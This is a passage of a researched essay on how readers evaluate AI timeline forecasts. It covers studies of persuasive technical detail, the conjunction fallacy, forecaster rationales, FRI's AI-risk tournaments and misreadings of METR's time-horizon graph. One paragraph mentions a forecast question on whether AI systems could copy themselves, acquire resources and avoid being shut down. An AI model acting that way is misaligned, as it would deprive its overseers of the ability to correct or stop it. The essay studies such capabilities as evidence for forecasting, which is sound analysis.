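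The overall advantage is small, a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. The medical group had only 16 participants, so its result is very weak evidence. The equation did not impress the mathematicians and scientists, but they did not reliably rate the abstract lower for it either. They may have assumed that the full paper explained the symbols. Experience reading research did not reduce the effect, since people who had read more than 100 reports responded to the equation at least as strongly as those who had read between 10 and 100.

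The experiment used one equation and two abstracts, so its result is only suggestive. If it holds more widely, a lawyer or civil servant may think better of an AI forecast because it rests on a simulation model whose equations they can't follow. An engineer is less likely to be impressed by a meaningless equation, but the equations in AI forecasts usually make mathematical sense. They depend on a number, such as the yearly growth in computing power, that may be wrong, and a reader can't judge that number from mathematical training alone.

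### Irrelevant technical detail

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant brain science to explanations of psychological findings. One of these findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view, and a bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants read these explanations with a remark about brain scans and circuits in the frontal lobe.

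The table shows the average ratings by 81 novices, from −3 to 3.

| | Good explanations | Bad explanations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without neuroscience | 0.86 | −0.73 | 1.59 |
| With neuroscience | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.74 |

Adding irrelevant brain science made bad explanations seem better to novices, which cut the gap between their ratings of good and bad explanations by more than half. Students taking a neuroscience course responded similarly. Neuroscience experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying with the irrelevant detail. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, participants who compared a good and a bad explanation directly generally picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience.

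Adding neuroscience to an explanation also makes it longer, and Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found that length and neuroscience each made an explanation more satisfying. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites further evidence that people prefer explanations with more causes. A hundred-page AI forecast that discusses chips, data, algorithms and investment may therefore gain credibility from its length and its number of causes, whether or not those causes support the predicted date.

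Later evidence also shows that irrelevant neuroscience raises ratings of explanations, but whether it hides bad reasoning is much less clear. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered online study with 430 participants, from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. The irrelevant detail raised ratings mostly among participants with less expertise. The study found no reliable sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones, so it doesn't support the idea that irrelevant neuroscience narrows the gap between them.

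The same team had spent years running a classroom version with one of the explanations, and the results from its 887 students were different again. On a scale from −2 to 2, the neuroscience lowered their rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed their rating of the bad one. This pattern became stable only after about 400 students, and results varied widely between classes. The classroom results show that small samples can mislead, although Weisberg and colleagues' 81 novices each rated many more explanations.

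A meta-analysis of 60 experiments, which Väth and colleagues cite, found a mild average effect on non-experts, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was larger for ratings of satisfaction and understanding than for ratings of how convincing the material was or for mock jurors' verdicts. Technical detail may increase readers' sense that they understand a forecast more than it increases their belief in it.

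Perhaps the more worrying result in the online study, apart from the role of neuroscience, is that people rated good explanations only 0.69 points higher than bad ones on a scale from −3 to 3. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, even though the bad ones explained nothing. The gap was not reliably larger among people with more expertise, and some of the neuroscientists gave an empty restatement two or three points.

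AI forecasts can contain the same kind of restatement. "AI will do the work of a software engineer by 2029 because its engineering skills will have reached a professional level by then" gives no reason for the date, but adding a sentence about longer context windows and better training rewards makes it sound like an explanation. Jargon from outside neuroscience can also persuade readers. The Jury Expert's *Looks Like Science, Must Be True* (2015) describes experiments in which people found claims for shark cartilage more convincing when the text contained terms such as "angiogenesis inhibitor". Technical language probably raises non-specialists' opinion of an AI forecast a little, but whether it also makes them worse at noticing an empty argument is unknown.

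### Charts that repeat the text

An early experiment suggested that a picture of a brain made an article more credible. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people, reported in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*. When they combined their data with the original results, the picture raised ratings by about 0.07 points on a four-point scale.

Aner Tal and Brian Wansink made a similar claim about charts in *Blinded with Science* (2014). Participants read about a fictional drug that cut the share of people catching a cold from 87% to 47%. Some also saw a bar chart of the same two numbers. According to Newswise's *Blinded by Non-Science*, a press release from the researchers' university, 96.6% of those who saw the chart believed the drug worked, compared with 67.7% of those who did not.

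These percentages come from about 60 people. One of the 29 who saw the chart doubted the drug, compared with 10 of the 31 who didn't see it. In a second experiment, with 56 students, the version with the chart was again more persuasive. In a third, with 57 people, Tal and Wansink replaced the chart with the drug's chemical formula. Spokane Public Radio's *Just Seeing Charts and Graphs Makes Drug Claims More Credible* (2014) reports that those who saw the formula expected the drug to work two hours longer.

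Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, suspected that Tal and Wansink's bar chart had just helped people grasp the size of the drug's effect. In their four experiments, with 623 people, text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less so. In the first experiment, with 123 people, 87% of those who saw the chart believed the drug worked, compared with 90% of those who didn't. The chart groups in the original and the replication were fairly similar, so the main difference is that Tal and Wansink's 31 participants without a chart were unusually sceptical. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the study. Dragicevic and Jansen did not test the chemical formula, so that result still rests on a single small experiment.

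The experiments also measured understanding. Participants imagined giving the drug to 20 people who would otherwise have caught a cold, and estimated how many would still catch one. The best answer was 11. In the first experiment, the average error was about a third smaller with the chart. In the second, where the version without a chart repeated the numbers as digits, the error did not differ reliably. Across all four experiments, the chart seems to have helped understanding very slightly.

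There is therefore little reason to expect a chart to make an AI forecast more credible just by being there. But the trend charts in AI forecasts, such as the one published by METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, show many data points. They often also have a fitted line that continues into the future and an axis on which each step multiplies the value. Such charts can persuade readers for a good reason, because the points are evidence, or for a bad one, because the line makes one possible future look like the only one. An experiment whose chart only repeats two numbers as bars, with no projection, cannot show which happens.

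### Fluent delivery

Many people hear about AI forecasts in podcast interviews, where a forecaster who speaks easily may seem to have better reasons than one who hesitates. The most famous evidence for this comes from *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), by Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly. They coached an actor, playing "Dr. Myron L. Fox", to give a lecture on game theory and medical education full of double talk, invented words and contradictions, and to deliver it with warmth and humour. Three groups totalling 55 people, mostly educators and mental health professionals, heard the lecture or watched it on film, and most of their questionnaire answers were favourable.

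The study had no comparison group in which the actor gave a sensible talk or a dull speaker gave the nonsensical one, so it cannot show that his manner produced the favourable answers. Some questions were also about his delivery, such as whether he seemed interested in his subject, so a listener who noticed that the lecture was empty could still honestly answer yes.

In *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited* (2014), Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original film to new groups of students, who also rated the lecture favourably. But when Peer and Babad asked directly about learning, the students did not claim to have learned much. The result of this better test contradicts the usual moral of the story, that a charming speaker can make an audience believe it has learned something from nonsense.

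In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2013), Shana Carpenter and colleagues tested the effect of fluent delivery by showing students one of two short films. In both, the same speaker used the same script to explain why calico cats are nearly always female. In one film she stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke without notes. In the other she hunched over her notes and read haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember about twice as much as the others expected to, but on a test a few minutes later, the two groups remembered about the same amount.

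*Instructor Fluency Leads to Higher Confidence in Learning, but Not Better Learning* (Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports the same pattern. The finding seems solid enough to expect that people will overestimate how much they learned from a smoothly delivered interview about AI. It does not show that they will accept a bad argument, because the explanation of calico cats was correct in both films and the students' task was to remember it. To test whether fluency affects how well people tell sound arguments from flawed ones, an experiment would need a fluent speaker and a halting speaker to each give one of both kinds.

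### Why a detailed story seems more likely

Written AI scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, describe a chain of events with dates, companies and motives. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less probable as a whole, because one more thing has to happen.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, coined the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In July 1982 they tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress. As Yudkowsky's *Conjunction Fallacy* describes, one group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. Both groups gave low probabilities, but the second group's were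 higher. That cannot be right, because whenever both events happen, the suspension happens too.

No analyst contradicted themselves, since each saw only one statement. Those who read about the suspension alone may not have thought of anything that would cause it, while the other group was given a cause. If so, the error was the first group's low estimate, and the mention of Poland helped the second group avoid it. The two sets of estimates still can't both be right. People who read an AI scenario are in the second group's position, because they see the detailed version and not the bare claim.

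Other experiments by Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a plausible cause can make the longer statement seem more likely. They asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58% chose the second. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two different men, so the age could not help explain the heart attack, the proportion fell to 29%.

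A motive can have the same effect. Students ranked possible conclusions of a police investigation into a businessman with a smuggling conviction. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the possibility was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. Adding the motive should have made the possibility seem less likely, because he might have killed the employee for some other reason.

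People make the mistake even when they can see both statements. In October 1980, after Björn Borg had won Wimbledon five times in a row, 93 people ranked possible results of a future final in which he played. Of these, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. In a similar problem about rolls of a die, 65% of students chose the option that had to be less likely, even though they could win $25. Explaining the logic helped more. When Tversky and Kahneman showed other students the correct argument about the die alongside a tempting but wrong one, 76% recognised the correct one.

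Some psychologists have objected that people understand "and" differently from logicians. Asked how many people are "bank tellers and feminists", someone might count everyone who is either. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, tested this with 1,032 people in a preregistered replication of a later study. Each participant read about Linda, who had been concerned with social justice as a student, and estimated how many of 100 people like her fitted a description. The average was 9.9 for "bank tellers", 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists", and 19.6 for the stricter wording "bank tellers and are feminists", so the meaning of "and" does not explain the higher estimates.

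The same participants read about James, a rebellious son of artists. They estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like him were Republicans and that 15.2 were Republicans and artists, so on average they did not make the conjunction error. The error is real, but it depends on the story. Neither the Linda problem nor the James problem involves a prediction, and the replication did not repeat the experiment with the professional forecasters. Still, in Tversky and Kahneman's heart attack problem, the error was twice as common when the added detail could help explain the event, and AI scenarios consist largely of such explanations. This is probably the effect in this section most likely to mislead readers of AI forecasts, though nobody appears to have measured its size in that setting.

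### The arithmetic of a five-step scenario

Suppose the columnist who expects AI to do the work of a software engineer by 2029 explains how it will happen. An AI company builds a system that writes nearly all of the company's code. The system speeds up the company's research, which produces another system that can run a project for weeks without help. The company sells this system at a price other firms can afford, and those firms hand over their engineering work before the end of 2029.

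Each step sounds likely, and a reader might give each one 80%. If the steps are independent of one another, the probability of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A reader who finds every step convincing should therefore still put the odds at two to one against the story. With ten such steps, the story would have about an 11% chance of coming true.

The steps in a real scenario are rarely independent. If the first step makes the others much more likely, so that each later step has a 95% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of about 65%. To multiply correctly, a reader has to use the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have occurred. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities of closely connected steps can make a reasonable scenario look absurd.

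The story's ending is also more likely than the story itself, because it could come about in other ways. Firms might hand their engineering work to AI by 2029 even if the company in the story fails and a competitor succeeds. Suppose the story has a 33% chance of happening, and AI would still do the work by 2029 in 30% of the cases where the story goes wrong. The columnist's headline claim then has a probability of about 53%. A critic who shows that one step is unlikely has weakened the story, but the headline claim may have other support. A reader who was persuaded by the story should give the claim a lower probability after noticing how many things had to go right, unless there are enough other routes to the same result.

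### When equations and scenarios add evidence

An equation can help readers judge a forecast if they can change its inputs. Suppose the columnist claims that AI will be able to do an engineer's job once developers train it with 1,000 times as much computing power as today, and that the amount they use grows fourfold every year. The number of years until then is

years = log(multiple needed) ÷ log(yearly growth)

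With the columnist's figures, the answer is 5.0 years. If the system needs ten times as much computing power as the columnist thinks, the answer rises only to 6.6 years. If computing power only doubles each year, the answer is 10 years. From the equation, a reader can see that the growth rate deserves more scrutiny than the exact requirement, which is hard to see when the argument is in words. Readers can also check one part without expertise in the others, so a chip analyst can check the growth rate and a software engineer can ask whether computing power is what the system lacks.

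Neither the equation nor a simulation is itself a reason to believe that the multiple is 1,000. A simulation typically draws each input at random from a range the author chose and repeats the calculation thousands of times. Running it 100,000 times instead of 1,000 makes the resulting probability more stable but no better supported, because the ranges are the same. When authors publish their ranges and code, other people can substitute their own assumptions and see whether the date changes. When they publish only the final curve, readers are in much the same position as Eriksson's participants, who were shown unexplained symbols.

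A scenario can similarly show readers assumptions they would miss in a bare date. The columnist's five steps, for example, might make a reader notice that the forecast depends on firms handing over the work as well as on AI being able to do it. Someone who manages software teams could then object that large firms take years to change how they approve code. A scenario can also add evidence by describing a workable route the reader had not thought of, which is the charitable reading of the analysts' response to Poland. How much evidence it adds depends on whether the route would withstand that manager's objections, not on how vividly the columnist describes it.

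Dates on the intermediate steps let readers test a scenario before its end. If the columnist puts the first step in 2027 and it happens on time, the chance that the remaining four all happen rises to 41% in the version of the example where the steps are independent. If it doesn't happen on time, the story as written has failed two years before its conclusion was due. This works only if the columnist has defined the step clearly enough for readers to check whether it happened.

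## What happens when forecasters and experts read each other's reasons

Most readers in the experiments so far spent little time on a text and gained nothing by judging it well. Skilled forecasters with weeks to read and a reward for being right might be harder to mislead. But even they can learn from a rationale only if accurate forecasters write differently from inaccurate ones. Psychologists have looked for such differences in predictions about world politics, and other researchers have measured whether trained raters agree about the quality of intelligence reports. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting tournaments, has had forecasters and experts debate AI with one another.

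### What accurate forecasters write

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, analysed rationales from tournaments run by a research agency of the US intelligence community. (The figures here come from the manuscript, which a journal published as *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*) One tournament question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile between 20 June and 30 September 2019.

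One forecaster answered by imagining what Kim Jong Un does when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. The second was using a comparison class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often such things happen. Karvetski and colleagues trained a computer model to recognise comparison classes. They also used existing software to score how far each rationale weighed opposing considerations. A rationale that often uses "however" scores higher than one that often uses "moreover".

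The researchers averaged each forecaster's scores and correlated the averages with accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 2019 data cover 485 paid online workers. The data from the Good Judgment Project, which ran from 2010 to 2015, cover forecasters ranging from the untrained to superforecasters, people with top records in scored tournaments.

| Feature of the rationales | Correlation with accuracy, 2019 | Correlation with accuracy, Good Judgment Project |
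|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Weighing opposing considerations | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words, such as "perhaps" | 0.17 | 0.03 |

These correlations are real but small. A reader who compared two randomly chosen forecasters and backed the one who used comparison classes more would pick the more accurate forecaster about 56% of the time in the 2019 data and 60% in the Good Judgment data, compared with 50% by chance. These estimates assume that the scores follow a bell curve. Even this level of accuracy requires many rationales from each forecaster. The average forecaster in 2019 supplied about 57, while a reader of an AI timeline often has one.

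The Good Judgment project's training course may explain part of the stronger relationship in its data, because the course taught forecasters to use comparison classes and also warned them about overconfidence and other errors. Tentative words did not predict accuracy in that project. Forecasters who wrote longer rationales were slightly more accurate in 2019, with a correlation of 0.12, which gives weak support to readers who find long explanations more satisfying.

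Forecasters can also learn to write rationales with the right features without becoming much more accurate. In the project's fourth year, some forecasters knew they would be judged on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines rather than on their accuracy. Among trained people working alone, those judged on their rationales wrote 62 words on average, compared with 46 for the others, but were no more accurate. The same was true of teams. An analysis of all four years did find a small benefit from this kind of grading, 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for working in a team. Grading raised the model's scores for comparison classes as much as training did, but training improved accuracy about twice as much. If readers of AI forecasts began to reward base rates and counterarguments, forecasters would probably include more of both, and these features would then be a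 weaker sign of who is accurate.

Readers also cannot rely on forecasters' own descriptions of their methods. In the fourth year, forecasters could tick a box to say they had considered a comparison class. Ticking the box correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the computer model's analysis of the text.

This evidence comes from short notes on questions that mostly resolved within a year. The rationales in the 2019 data averaged 73 words. The essay *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* points out that nearly all forecasting tournaments have more than 30 questions, which makes it hard to spend ten hours on any one question. Nobody has established whether the same features distinguish good hundred-page AI forecasts from bad ones.

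### How far trained raters agree

People may recognise sound reasoning without counting its features. If so, two careful readers of the same text should give it similar marks.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons, the US Congress required the intelligence agencies to adopt standards for analysis. Their assessors use a detailed marking scheme to check, for example, whether a report explains its uncertainties, separates evidence from assumptions and considers alternatives. For *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues recruited 15 people with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience of marking essays. The raters trained for two hours, comparing marks and settling their differences, then independently marked 64 reports on invented intelligence problems.

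The table shows the reliability of the marks, which is the share of their variation that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the raters.

| Number of raters whose marks are averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

Nearly two thirds of the variation in a single rater's marks had to do with the rater, but most raters described themselves as fairly or somewhat confident in their assessments. Marcoci and colleagues recommend using at least three raters. Dropping one criterion, about charts and other visual information, helped almost as much as going from three raters to six.

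The raters' complaints help explain why they disagreed. They felt the scheme rewarded a report for features such as headings that separated evidence from judgment, even when the analyst had used them badly. One rater noticed that a report could score very well without answering the question. Another objected that an analyst who stated a probability and explained it wrongly could score lower than one who gave no explanation.

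AI forecasts are probably harder to mark than these reports, each of which answered a puzzle that came with all the information needed to solve it. A reader of an AI forecast also has to judge whether the data are genuine and what the forecaster has left out. Senior assessors might apply the scheme more consistently, but real intelligence reports are also harder to assess, and Marcoci and colleagues leave open which would matter more. Raters can also agree and still be wrong, since fifteen raters who all miss leaked test questions will give the forecast the same undeserved mark.

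So one reviewer's opinion that an AI forecast is well argued is weak evidence that it is. The experiment proposed earlier on sound and flawed forecasts has the same problem, so the researchers would need several experts, working separately, to decide which texts are flawed.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, FRI recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the tournament's design and its forecasts of AI progress. Participants made individual forecasts, then revised their forecasts and reasons with a team. FRI gave prizes for good rationales, so participants had a reason to argue well. Because the outcomes of forecasts about the distant future won't be known for decades, FRI scored those forecasts partly by how well people predicted what other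 skilled forecasters would say, which also gave participants a reason to listen to each other.

The two groups' final forecasts were still far apart. The table gives the final medians. The figures for catastrophe and extinction come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), FRI's report on a later project.

| Question | Subject | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
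| When will advanced AI exist? | Capability | 2060 | 2046 |
| Will Nick Bostrom say by 2050 that AGI exists? | Capability | 20.5% | 46% |
| Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2100? | Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | Catastrophe | 0.38% | 3% |

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a demanding two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a particular Atari game quickly. The second question does not define AGI and leaves the verdict to Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI.

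The groups often agreed about the near future. The experts predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters predicted 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. The groups disagreed more about AI than about the tournament's other subjects.

Reading each other's reasons brought the superforecasters' forecasts closer together. The standard deviation of their dates for advanced AI fell by 38% during the tournament, and that of their answers about Bostrom fell by 42%. Among the AI experts, the same measures rose by 35% and 207%. But only nine AI experts answered the first question and five the second, so one person's change of mind could account for the experts' figures. The superforecasters' convergence is harder to dismiss because it involved about thirty people. They may have recognised the better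 arguments, or few of them may have wanted to be the outlier. Either way, their thirty forecasts deserve less weight than thirty made independently.

The arguments in the teams' summaries were of very mixed quality. Teams arguing for early dates cited impressive recent progress and the possibility that AI would keep improving predictably with scale. They also cited other people's opinions, noting that those who have spent the most time thinking about timelines tend to expect AI soonest. That may be because thinking about timelines leads people to expect AI soon, or because people who already expect it soon are more inclined to spend time on the subject. Teams arguing for late dates said that AI would need new breakthroughs and suggested, among other things, that we may live in a simulation where nobody can build AGI.

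The superforecasters' views were also unstable. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070, but only 3% by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so if the same 78 people answered both questions, some contradicted themselves. Similarly, 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, yet 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, which meant by the end of 2072. FRI offered no reward for accuracy in this survey, and the participants had not discussed their answers. Still, if people's answers change when a question is reworded, it is hard to tell whether an argument has changed their minds.

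After FRI published the results, critics doubted that the tournament had tested the case for AI risk. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant had not noticed anyone in the expert group with substantial knowledge of machine learning, and another thought that people had lost interest as the months went on.

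### Eight weeks of argument about catastrophe

FRI ran its next project partly to test these criticisms. In April and May 2023 it held an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and had written good rationales in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject. FRI found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through a wider search.

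The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics first read a series of essays on the case for concern and could question specialists. Everyone debated on a forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

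| Probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The difference between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because concerned participants became less worried. Six of them lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the sceptics' arguments were apparently not the main reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they had lowered their estimates because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. Only one gave a reason that sounds like it came from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. The sceptics did not clearly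 move towards the other side. Five raised their estimates and four lowered them, and their median rose while their mean fell.

Rosenberg and colleagues checked whether the groups had understood each other by asking everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The answers largely matched. Concerned participants knew that sceptics thought it very hard to kill everyone and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Sceptics knew that the concerned group expected developers to cut corners and thought it technically difficult to give AI systems safe goals. This is moderate evidence that the disagreement was not a simple misunderstanding. But people can list an argument without grasping why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. A stricter test would be to show the summaries to outsiders and check whether they could tell which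 side had written them.

The definition of a catastrophe does not explain the disagreement either. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 1% and 32%.

The groups were much closer on AI capability. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed more on how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, and on what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The project shows that eight weeks of argument did little to settle the dispute about catastrophe. It is much weaker evidence about how argument affects capability forecasts,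 because the groups hardly disagreed on the broadest capability question.

### Why the two sides stayed apart

One possible explanation is that the sceptics could tell the arguments were weak. They objected that catastrophe requires many things to go wrong in a short time, and the columnist's five likely steps had only a 33% chance of all happening. But the concerned group replied that survival also requires many things to go right. If safety depends on five steps like those, the chance of safety is 33% and the chance of disaster is 67%. Both calculations are valid, but the first treats safety as the default and the second treats disaster as the default, and careful readers can disagree about which default is right.

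Comparison classes did not settle the disagreement either. The sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both groups were reasoning from past cases, as accurate geopolitical forecasters do, but the AI question has no obvious set of past cases like the one for the missile question.

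Another explanation is that the participants were stubborn. FRI chose them because they disagreed strongly, and people who have defended a view in public or in a tournament may find it hard to give up. But several participants did change their estimates when governments responded to GPT-4. Failing to persuade an opponent is also normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars had usually run studies together, which ought to be more persuasive than exchanging arguments.

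The best explanation is that the two sides had very different priors, the probabilities they held before considering the disputed evidence. To move from 0.1% to 25%, a sceptic would need evidence about 330 times as likely to appear if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it is not. The engineer in an earlier example needed evidence only four times as likely to move from 20% to 50%. A familiar theoretical argument cannot move a sceptic that far, because people have already made up their minds about it.

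Participants also looked for evidence that might bring them closer by 2030. They and FRI proposed about 250 questions, and FRI collected forecasts on the best 33. One of the most promising was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the pair of participants at the middle of the range, FRI calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

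That figure is small partly because of how probability works. A sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot also think there is a 20% chance that her estimate will be 1% by 2030. If she did, her estimate today should already be at least 0.2%. People with very low estimates must therefore expect to change them very little, even if they are open-minded. They can still be surprised, and the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds. Little of the evidence available in 2023 was of that kind.

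Even if the two sides started from different priors, one may have reasoned worse than the other, because a prior can itself rest on bad reasoning. Here the priors included different standards for what counts as a good reason. The concerned group put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics thought such arguments had a poor record in forecasting. This makes it hard to measure how well experts tell strong rationales from weak ones, because they may not agree on which are weak. FRI's exercises could not measure this, because neither set out to mix arguments with known flaws among sound ones. A fairer test would include a flawed argument for the reader's own side and check whether the reader objected.

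Even these readers relied partly on the opinions of people they trusted. For both groups, one of the most informative things they could learn by 2030 was whether their own peers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people would infer that a trusted colleague had seen surprising new evidence. That inference is sensible if the colleague is looking at the evidence directly, but if colleagues are all waiting to see what the others do, the group can keep an opinion that several of its members have begun to doubt.

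## How readers misread METR's time-horizon graph

The sceptics in FRI's debate wanted demonstrations rather than theory. Since March 2025, people who argue about AI timelines have at least had a graph of measured progress. METR's graph plots AI models by release date and by the length of software task they complete half the time, and the points climb steeply. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* (April 2026), AI researchers and Wall Street investors are obsessed with the graph, and it may be only a slight exaggeration to say it is holding up the global stock market.

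METR's Sydney Von Arx told MIT Technology Review that people are "reading too much into the graph". The journalist Derek Thompson, who quotes her, has compiled a list of misunderstandings. No experiment appears to have tested how well people understand the graph. The evidence comes from METR's corrections, critics' articles and mistakes in published commentary, which show which misreadings occur but not how common they are.

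### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR starts with tasks whose results a computer can check, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR times skilled professionals on the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no usable times for a task, it estimates how long the task would take.

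Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task. The formula in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, by METR (2026), simplifies to

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and METR chooses h and β to best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

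For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the fitted curve gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. It also gives the model an 81% chance of completing a one-hour task, 40% for a 24-hour task and 17% for a 167-hour task, which is a working month. But METR had no task longer than 30 hours, so the last figure depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

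METR then plots the horizons on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step up multiplies the value by the same factor. The points lie close to a straight line, so the horizon has been doubling at fairly regular intervals.

### What a 12-hour horizon does not mean

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the work an AI model can do, expressed as the time a skilled person would need for it. One common mistake is to think that a model with a 12-hour horizon can work unaided for 12 hours. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes METR as testing how long AI systems can "autonomously handle difficult real-world tasks", although it then correctly explains that the hours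 refer to human time.

A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model is reliable on tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, had mixed results on another third, and always failed on the rest, so retrying those would not help. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that a 50% success rate can be extremely useful to a researcher who checks every result and keeps the good ones, but is a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers.

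A model with a 12-hour horizon cannot do every job that takes a person 12 hours. Thomas Kwa, who co-authored the original paper, wrote a note for METR (2026) in January to correct this and similar misreadings. He reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model with a 12-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes for operating a computer this way. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

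Even within software, METR's tasks come with complete instructions and need little background knowledge. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) asks why people still write their own emails if AI can do hour-long tasks. His answer is largely that a good reply depends on earlier conversations and on what the sender wants, which the AI doesn't know. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, so a "12-hour task" might take an employee who knows the project much less time.

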